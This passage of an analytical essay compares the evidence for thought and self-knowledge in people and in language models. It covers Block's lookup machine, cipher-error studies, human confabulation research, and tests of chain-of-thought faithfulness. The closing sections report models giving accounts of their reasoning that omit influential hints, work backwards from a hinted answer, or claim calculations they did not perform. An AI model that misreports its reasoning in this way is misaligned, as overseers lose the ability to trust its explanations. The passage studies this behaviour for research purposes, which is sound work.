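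The parallels also do not show that mechanisms are irrelevant. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because only so many letters can be typed in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. It answers each later sentence in the same way, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

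Block denies that this is prejudice against unfamiliar minds. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent merely because their brains processed information differently. He excludes only one way of producing behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only passes each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learned of this would stop admiring his chess, although none of his moves had changed.

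Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with Block's set-up, in which the machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent.

A real language model does not have room to store a reply to every conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in $10^{100}$ made sense, $10^{300}$ would remain, whereas Millière and Buckner put the number of adjustable values in a large model at between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. The model must therefore work out most of its replies somehow, but it can still retrieve some, like a student who has found the answer key online. For this reason, Millière and Buckner treat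 retrieval as the null hypothesis, much as followers of Morgan's Canon treat associative learning, and look for evidence against it.

Block's example supports the premise that a system can't think if it merely looks up stored replies, but the original argument needs a broader premise. The description "It predicts the next token" doesn't specify whether the model looks the token up or works it out. To rule out thinking, a critic has to describe how the model arrives at the token.

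### When a lower-level explanation takes over

Even so, a full account of the lower level might seem to make talk of thinking redundant. The philosopher Norman Malcolm made a similar argument about humans in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). In his example, a man climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. Malcolm reasoned that if the state of the man's nervous system and the laws of physiology were enough to move his limbs, he would have climbed whether or not he wanted the hat, so his wanting it would not explain the climb. This doesn't follow if his wanting the hat depends on the state of his brain, because without the wish his brain would have been in a different state, and he might have stayed on the ground.

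In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Daniel Dennett replied to Malcolm that a behaviour can have a mechanism and still be rational. We tend to look for a mechanism when reasons fail, for instance when a tumour makes someone violent, and Dennett argued that this misleads us into associating mechanisms with the absence of reasons. The best way to predict a chess program, one of his regular examples, is to ask which move would be good, although everyone agrees that a mechanism produces each move. The mechanism explains how the program does what a good player would do.

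Jaegwon Kim gave Malcolm's worry its most influential form, the exclusion argument. Suppose the loan officer's belief that the baker will repay depends on a brain state but is not identical to it. That brain state is enough to cause the hand movements by which the officer signs. An effect does not have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it, except in unusual cases such as two bullets hitting the heart at once. So the belief seems to play no part in causing the movements. Kim thought the way to preserve the causal role of beliefs was to identify them with the physical states that cause the behaviour.

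This argument applies to people as well as machines. If a language model has no beliefs because arithmetic is enough to explain its behaviour, then the officer has none because neurons are enough to explain the officer's. The argument also counts against saying that a model predicts tokens, since that is itself a fairly high-level description. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) considers a stricter critic who insists that models merely crunch numbers and do not even predict words. It replies that training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so it is right to call the model more than a number cruncher. But anyone who accepts this reply has given up the rule that only the lowest level counts, and needs a new reason to reject higher-level descriptions, such as those that mention beliefs.

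Stephen Yablo offered a different way of choosing between levels in *Mental Causation* (1992). Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "it was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon ignores green. The proportionate cause is that the triangle was red, which includes what made the difference and little else. Similarly, a slightly different pattern of firing neurons would still have led the officer to pick the baker, as long as the officer still believed she would repay. That belief is therefore a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern.

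On this view, a lower-level explanation replaces a higher-level one when details that the higher one leaves out affect the behaviour. Dennett often used the example of a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of its burrow, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the well-known version of the story, it does so forty times. A wasp that wanted to know whether the burrow was safe would have no reason to check again, whereas a fixed routine triggered by the cricket's position predicts every check. But Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist whose observations the story is based on, also found wasps that stopped checking after two or three rounds, which the fixed routine does not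 predict.

The wasp example suggests a general test for explanations that say a behaviour is "just" a simple mechanism. There is reason to prefer such a deflationary explanation if it predicts errors that the richer explanation does not. If both predict the same behaviour, the deflationary explanation may still be true, but it gives no reason to reject the richer one.

### Trying the test on language models

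McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, used next-word prediction to work out in advance where language models would fail. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.) One of their tasks was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is

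$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

Only one sentence correctly decodes a coded message, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and how common the right sentence is in ordinary English should not matter. But a model learns the first factor only approximately, so several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. The approximation should also be worse for tasks that seldom appear in the training text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected more errors when the right answer was unlikely text, and when the task was rare but no harder than a common one.

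They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and both predictions mostly held. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages for shifts of one, three and thirteen places, which are common online, and fewer than 3 per cent for any other shift. The wrong answers also fit the prediction. Where one message said names were "chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed". In another, it replaced a sentence about a university professor with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

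The richer explanation would be that GPT-4 had learned the cipher's method and was applying it. That explanation predicts no such drop, because someone who can count back thirteen letters can count back twelve. The deflationary explanation clearly passes the test here. It also meets Yablo's condition, because the frequency of a shift on the internet made a large difference to what GPT-4 did, even though that frequency is irrelevant to the method.

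This result does not establish that "it does not think". McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they allow that models may be able to do the harder ones. They did not test people on the same tasks, but people also read likely sentences more easily and do better on practised tasks, although the researchers suspect that people are less affected. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models text would probably favour likely outputs, and that anything that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. So a thinker that had learned in this way might make the same errors.

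The evidence is also mixed. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method than GPT-4's. GPT-4 itself correctly decoded many sentences from news reports that it had presumably never seen in code. It should have failed on these if it were only retrieving stored answers, the mechanism that ruled out intelligence in Block's machine.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines the broader strategy of arguing from a lack of robustness. Critics collect tasks where a model's apparent ability breaks down and conclude that it never had a mind. The paper holds that this argument tends to assume its conclusion. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one such assumption, that a system either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it completely. Without that assumption, GPT-4's errors show that it had at best a patchy grasp of ciphers, but they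 are weak evidence about whether it could reason about anything else.

The verdict can change with the model. In a follow-up by the same team, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with additional training to reason in steps before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely, but it handled most rare tasks about as well as common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100 per cent of the time and from the second letters 99.9 per cent of the time, though the second letters took many more tokens of hidden reasoning. A difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i".

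McCoy and colleagues conclude that anyone explaining a system's behaviour by its training has to consider all of that training, including the training to reason. No published study seems to have repeated these tests on later models, which are far more capable than o1-preview. Someone who dismisses a current model as a next-token predictor should therefore say which errors they expect it to make as a result, and check whether it makes them. If it doesn't, the description may still be true, but it no longer has any advantage over the richer explanation.

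### The gaming problem

The strongest reason to discount a machine's behaviour as evidence of a mind is that the machine may have learned to imitate the behaviour, and this reason applies however simple or complex its mechanism is. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called this the gaming problem in a 2023 essay in *Aeon*, *To understand AI sentience, first understand it in animals*. When an octopus nurses an injured arm, the behaviour is some evidence of pain, partly because the octopus cannot have learned it from descriptions of people in pain. A language model has learned from a vast number of such descriptions. It can produce the words of someone in pain because those words tend to come next, whether or not it feels anything. Gaming in this sense requires only that a system has access to the outward signs of a mind and that its training rewards it for reproducing them, not that it intends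 to deceive.

If a chatbot would write "please stop, that hurts" about as often without feelings as with them, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the sentence should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether it has feelings. The same sentence from a stranger in the street is good evidence of pain, because people seldom say it for no reason. This standard is stricter for the machine, but it is not a double standard, because how each speaker came to produce the words affects how strong the evidence is.

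One response is to test only systems that cannot have copied the signs. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed asking an AI system increasingly demanding questions about inner experience, such as whether it could survive the loss of its body. She limited the test to systems with no access to information about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) calls this restriction a potentially insurmountable problem for testing language models, because their training text is full of talk about experience. To remove that talk, engineers would have to take out most novels and letters and much ordinary conversation.

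Another reply is that people also learn to talk about their minds by listening to others. They do, but a child cries when it falls over long before it learns the word "pain", and its parents teach the word by using it on such occasions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a related point about checking behavioural signs against known cases. For humans we can use first-person reports, and for animals we can reason from the human case because we share much of their biology, but there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI. The paper suggests that better evidence would require a system's reports and its later behaviour to predict each other. That would exclude a chatbot that complains of pain and then carries on as if nothing had happened, though a good enough imitation of people would include the later behaviour too.

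Defenders of machine minds can also argue that training on human text may produce the underlying causes of mind-like behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a physics textbook, whose words are easier to predict with some internal grasp of physics. This reply works well for reasoning but poorly for feelings. A system that reliably solves new physics problems has to do much of what a physicist does, so calling it an imitation of problem-solving makes little difference. But a system could, like a novelist, represent in great detail how a person in pain behaves without being in pain.

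Block noticed a similar difference in 1981. An actor who feels nothing can perfectly pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. To find a case, Block had to invent the lookup machine, which stores all its replies. A real model cannot do this, so the exception is of limited help to sceptics. The gaming problem is therefore a serious objection to treating a chatbot's claims about its feelings as evidence that it has them, but a much weaker objection to treating its correct solution of a problem it has not seen before as evidence of intelligence.

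If behaviour is poor evidence of feeling, researchers can look inside the system instead. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) discusses searching for features of a system's architecture and computations that might indicate consciousness. These features are harder than behaviour to acquire by copying human sentences. But they are evidence only if the right computations are enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny, so the paper recommends stating the results as probabilities.

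The gaming problem also doesn't support the claim that a model lacks feelings, because a likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither side. A chatbot can learn from internet text to say it has feelings, and developers can just as easily train it to deny having them, so its denials are no better evidence than its claims of feeling.

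## How well people know the causes of their own behaviour

People's statements about their own minds usually get much more credit than a chatbot's. If the loan officer says that the baker got the loan because of her steady income, most listeners will accept this without asking for proof. They assume that the officer knows the reason by introspection, the process that gives someone knowledge of their own mental states that outside observers do not share. How safe this assumption is depends on what the officer is reporting, which could be:

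- a current experience ("I feel uneasy about this file")
- the content of a decision ("I've decided to lend to the baker")
- the cause of a decision ("I picked her because her income is steady").

A claim about a cause goes further than the other two, because it has to pass the interventionist test. The officer may remember thinking about the baker's income and then picking her, without knowing whether the thought made any difference.

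### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people lack insight into the causes of their own behaviour comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality, and then asked them why they had chosen it.

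In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, people picked the pair of stockings on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood or were "dealing with a madman". The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments.

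People can also attribute their behaviour to something that had no effect on it. In another of the experiments, students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories shared within their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, sheerness seems a more plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings than its position on a table. These explanations are often correct, because plausible causes are often the real ones. An explanation that is false, but that the person sincerely believes, is a confabulation.

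If this theory is right, someone who was not there should explain the behaviour about as well as the person who did it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether she was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her in four ways and then judged how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the application, answered only general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

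| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other ratings, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. The test is demanding but fair, and later researchers have also used it to defend introspection.

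Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their evidence was limited because they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, attention and plans, so they doubted reports of causes much more than reports of experience or mental content.

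### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can also be mistaken about what they decided. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

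Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27 per cent. Counting swaps they identified in an interview afterwards raised the overall figure to 26 per cent at most. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness". Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap.

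Independent raters found the reasons people gave for the swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some of the reasons given for swapped faces can't have been true. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they had chosen the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice. One participant, holding the photograph of a solemn woman, said they had picked her for her smile.

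Participants mainly failed to remember or check which face they had picked. Because they wrongly believed they had picked the face in front of them, it was sensible to look at that face for a reason. The experiment shows that a false reason can sound exactly like a true one, but it doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false.

The size of the effect probably also depends on the decision. Few people have strong reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another's, and *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident confabulation to decisions that have weak internal support. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. They seem to have relied more on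 their hand's movement than on the face to judge what they had chosen.

### The patient with the shovel

The most dramatic confabulations come from people treated for severe epilepsy with surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. After the surgery, a picture shown briefly to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere usually controls speech.

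In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient, known as P.S., a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. They asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for behaviour whose causes it has no access to.

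Researchers have since disputed how completely the operation divides the mind. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate whether something had appeared, and where, across their whole field of view. They could do so in speech or with either hand, but they could not compare pictures on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves consciousness whole. Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that the patients may have answered correctly through remaining connections between the hemispheres, or because one hemisphere picked up cues from movements that the other had started.

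This dispute matters more for the question of how many minds a split-brain patient has than for confabulation. On either view, P.S. explained his choice of the shovel without being able to report the snow scene that prompted it. His case shows that someone can sincerely explain an action without access to its cause. But it is poor evidence of how often other people do so, because surgeons had cut the main route by which information about the scene could reach the brain areas that control his speech.

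### Interpreting ourselves

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we learn about our own beliefs, desires and intentions with the same ability we use to read other people's minds. In his view, we are directly aware only of what we see, hear and feel, including mental images and inner speech. We infer what we think or want from this sensory information and from our circumstances and behaviour. He thinks we do this so quickly and with so little awareness that we seem to observe our thoughts directly. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011), he holds that knowing our own thoughts differs from knowing someone else's only because we have extra sensory information about ourselves, such as inner speech.

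Split-brain patients are important to Carruthers's case. When Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of one of them, the man got up and said he was going to fetch a Coke. This presumably felt to him like knowing his own intention. Peters explains that, for Carruthers, the example shows we are not entitled to trust the feeling of direct access without further evidence, because we might all have that feeling whether or not we have the access.

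Direct-access theorists think that we have a separate way of knowing our own attitudes. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 that the mind contains a simple monitoring mechanism. When someone believes that it is raining, the mechanism takes that belief and produces another, "I believe that it is raining", without interpretation. Nichols and Stich think that people work out why they did something by reasoning, using the same fallible methods they use to explain other people, and do not claim that the mechanism detects causes. The stocking experiment is therefore compatible with both theories.

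In Carruthers's theory, people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, and these interpretations can be right. Someone with years of inner speech to go on should usually interpret themselves better than a stranger would. The theory leaves open how often people get their own thoughts right.

People may be wrong even about their current experience, which seems the safest thing for them to report. Early experimental psychology mainly studied such experience, but by the 1920s researchers had abandoned purely introspective methods, partly because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* recounts, science needs data that others can check. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel renewed the doubts in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). Many people think they see a large area clearly at any one moment, but if they keep looking straight ahead and slowly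 bring in a playing card from the side, they can't identify it until it is almost in front of them. Schwitzgebel also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He examines his feelings and sincerely denies it, but he is wrong.

These are good examples of mistakes about experience as it happens, but they are unusually hard cases. It is harder to judge how clear things are at the edge of one's vision than whether one's tooth hurts. Schwitzgebel fairly complains that philosophers who trust introspection keep choosing easy examples like severe pain, but his own examples can't show that people are wrong about the easy ones.

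### The defence of verbal reports

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the most systematic defence of verbal reports in a 1980 article and later in their book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can accurately report the information they are attending to during a task. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in their head can say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry two" as they go. If the task is short, they can also report accurately straight afterwards. But if they are asked why they did something, or are asked long afterwards, they have to infer part of the answer.

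On this view, many of Nisbett and Wilson's results are expected, because they asked people about causes those people had never attended to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them mid-process or coached them. To examine whether thinking aloud changes the thinking, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons in 2011. They found that simply voicing one's thoughts made almost no difference to performance, but having to explain them did change it.

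Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" they said people cannot report. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can classify anything people report correctly as content rather than process. Smith and Miller also reanalysed one of the original experiments, the study of the job applicant, and found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them.

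People in the stockings experiment may have been right about their reasons too. In their 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggest that people looked at the pairs from left to right and favoured a later pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection, and people who denied that it had influenced them were right about their own reasoning. The interviewer never asked about order. The last pair may also have looked sheerer to some people. "It looked sheerer" would then be a true report of what moved them, although they would not have known why it looked that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the experiment rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

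Newell and Shanks make the same complaint about much other research, that researchers ask people too little, too late or about the wrong thing. In one gambling game, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Researchers reported in 1997 that players began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which ones were bad. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more precise questions in 2004, players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. But precise questions may give people an idea they did not have before, which is one reason to compare their answers with those of observers who get the same questions.

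Better questions also seem to help with choice blindness. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, in which they say people miss about 80 per cent of the swaps. For some choices, a trained interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen, and for these choices participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide but can become aware of it with the right mental effort. The first claim seems right to me, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Someone who has just described a choice in detail will remember the chosen face better, which is enough to notice a swap even if they are wrong about why they preferred that face.

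### Comparing stated weights with real ones

To test how well people know the causes of their behaviour, researchers need an independent measure of those causes. One method is to have people make many choices between options with several attributes, estimate from the choices how much weight they gave each attribute, and compare these estimates with the weights they report.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loan officer judges 300 pairs of made-up applicants. In each pair, one applicant is better in a single respect: a steadier income, a higher income or an address in a richer street. A common model gives each applicant $i$ a value $V_i$ and makes the probability of choosing applicant A over applicant B depend on the difference:

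$$V_i = w_1x_{i1} + w_2x_{i2} + w_3x_{i3} \qquad P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Here $x$ is 1 for the applicant who has the advantage in question and 0 for the other, and $w$ is the weight of that advantage. If A is the favoured applicant and nothing else differs, then $V_A - V_B$ is simply $w$. So if the officer picks the favoured applicant in a proportion $p$ of the pairs, the weight is

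$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The officer picks the applicant with the steadier income in 88 of 100 pairs, so the log-odds of that choice are $\ln(88/12) \approx 1.99$. We then ask the officer how much each of the three attributes mattered, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the officer answers 90, 60 and 0. An observer who has watched all the choices guesses 80, 40 and 20. We divide each set of numbers by its largest so that we can compare them.

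| Attribute | Favoured applicant chosen | Estimated weight | Estimated, rescaled | Officer's report | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier income | 88 of 100 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Higher income | 62 of 100 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Richer street | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The officer is right about what mattered most but wrong about the street. The officer's reports differ from the estimated weights by 0.31 on average and have a correlation of 0.50 with them. The observer's guesses differ by 0.17 on average and have a correlation of 0.79. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, this officer has shown no privileged knowledge. An officer who answered 80, 20 and 40 would have matched the estimated weights almost exactly and done better than the observer.

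Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, described in a table by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. All nine varied at once, and the researchers fitted a computer model to find the weights that best predicted each person's choices. The model also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute alone, which older studies had ignored. Only about 40 per cent of participants weighed the attributes in full, as those studies had assumed everyone did.

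In two studies of choices between homes, the weights people said they gave each attribute correlated on average 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights estimated from their choices. In a third study, about films, the average was 0.57. Many people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

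Each observer then saw all of one participant's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. The correlations for the observers' descriptions were lower than those for the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore knew something about their choices that the observers did not.

This seems to contradict what Nisbett and Bellows found, but they compared group averages, across only five details of one application. If spilling coffee made one participant like the woman more and another like her less, each could know this about themselves even if the average effect was close to zero. Morris and colleagues compared each person's account with that person's own choices, so their study could detect individual knowledge much better.

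The observers' poorer results don't establish how people know their own weights. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and someone who kept thinking "too small" during the wait could have inferred later that size mattered to them, as Carruthers would expect. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the more likely explanation, but accept that memories of past choices or theories about oneself might explain part of the advantage.

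The conditions also favoured accuracy, because the table listed every attribute and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. Even so, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

By contrast, a recent student thesis (Farber, 2026) found little evidence of self-knowledge in 471 people who each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9 per cent correctly named the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, when guessing would give about 11 per cent. But simulations by Morris and colleagues suggested that it takes around 100 choices to estimate accurately how much each attribute matters to one person. The low figure may therefore partly reflect poor estimates of what mattered, though people might also know less about why they choose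 foods.

### When to believe a stated reason

People explain their own behaviour well when they report soon afterwards on a few things they were deliberately weighing, but badly when the influence was something they had no reason to notice, such as the order in which they looked at things. In both cases, their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The evidence comes mostly from small decisions. People have more to think about when they marry or change careers, but also more reason to deceive themselves, so it is not obvious that they know more about why they made those choices.

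The loan officer's remark about steady income therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, particularly if the officer made the decision that morning with the income figures in view. If the officer says the applicant's street made no difference, that claim deserves much less trust. The officer can honestly report not having thought about the street, but it could still have influenced the decision. A regulator who needs to know should change the addresses on some files and see whether the officer's decisions change. Even if the officer's stated reason is wrong about this applicant, it may still be useful as a commitment about how to treat the next one.

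## Language models' accounts of their own behaviour, judged by the same tests

If the bank replaced the loan officer with a language model, a customer who asked for its reasons would get an answer worded much like the officer's. A model can account for what it does in a chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they answer, or in an explanation that someone asks for afterwards. These roughly correspond to thinking aloud during a task and explaining oneself later, and Ericsson and Simon trusted people more when they thought aloud. Unlike a later explanation, a chain of thought can also help cause the answer, because the model continues from the steps it has written.

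### Adding 36 and 59

The closest parallel to human confabulation involves a simple sum. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. It describes two routes that run in parallel. One makes a rough estimate of the total, about 92. The other deals only with the last digit and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

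When asked how it had reached its answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This method is taught in schools and gives the right answer, but it does not match the two routes the researchers found.

The researchers also found that the model used the last-digit route to fill in the year of a journal's 36th volume in a list of references. The year was 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. The route passes the interventionist test, because when the researchers replaced the part of the network for "6 plus 9" with the part for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

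Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance. This account closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their choices with ideas shared in their culture.

Children make a similar mistake. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said they had, and reported the shortcut only later. Nobody concluded that these children had no insight into their own thinking, and one sum is equally weak evidence that a model has none. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

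Tracing a model's computation sometimes supports its account. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it finding the square root of 64, a step it had written down. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

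### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of faithfulness change something in the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions it, without looking inside the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, they put worked examples before a multiple-choice question and arranged them so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the new question and gave reasons unrelated to the pattern. This closely resembles the stockings experiment, because in both cases position influenced the choice and the explanation left it out.

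Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to each question and counted only the cases in which it changed the answer:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{answers that the hint changed}}$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rate as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or information about how the answer would be graded. Their rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a recent DeepSeek model. Training method and model family predicted the rate better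 than size did.

These figures depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This gap is not enough to support his suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A keyword search cannot reliably distinguish "the hint says B, so I'll choose B" from "the hint says B, but I should check", and a final answer has less room for such details. If the loan officer's notes mentioned an applicant's street and the letter to the applicant didn't, we would want to know why before calling it suppression.

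These results don't show that models do better than people, even though nobody in the stockings experiment mentioned position and even the worst of these models mentioned a quarter of the hints that swayed them. A model has to process a hint to answer the question, while a shopper has no reason to think about where a pair of stockings lies. Nisbett and Wilson also asked people directly whether position had mattered, whereas the hint tests measure only what a model mentions unprompted, so they detect omissions rather than denials. A closer human test would put the same hints in an exam and ask people to think aloud, but there seems to be no published study of this kind.

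Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers. A model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and something other than the stated arguments, such as a tendency to answer yes, probably explains both answers. Models trained to reason at length did this less but still did it. People who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests show the same pattern, so survey designers routinely reverse some questions to detect it.

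### When a model can control its written reasoning

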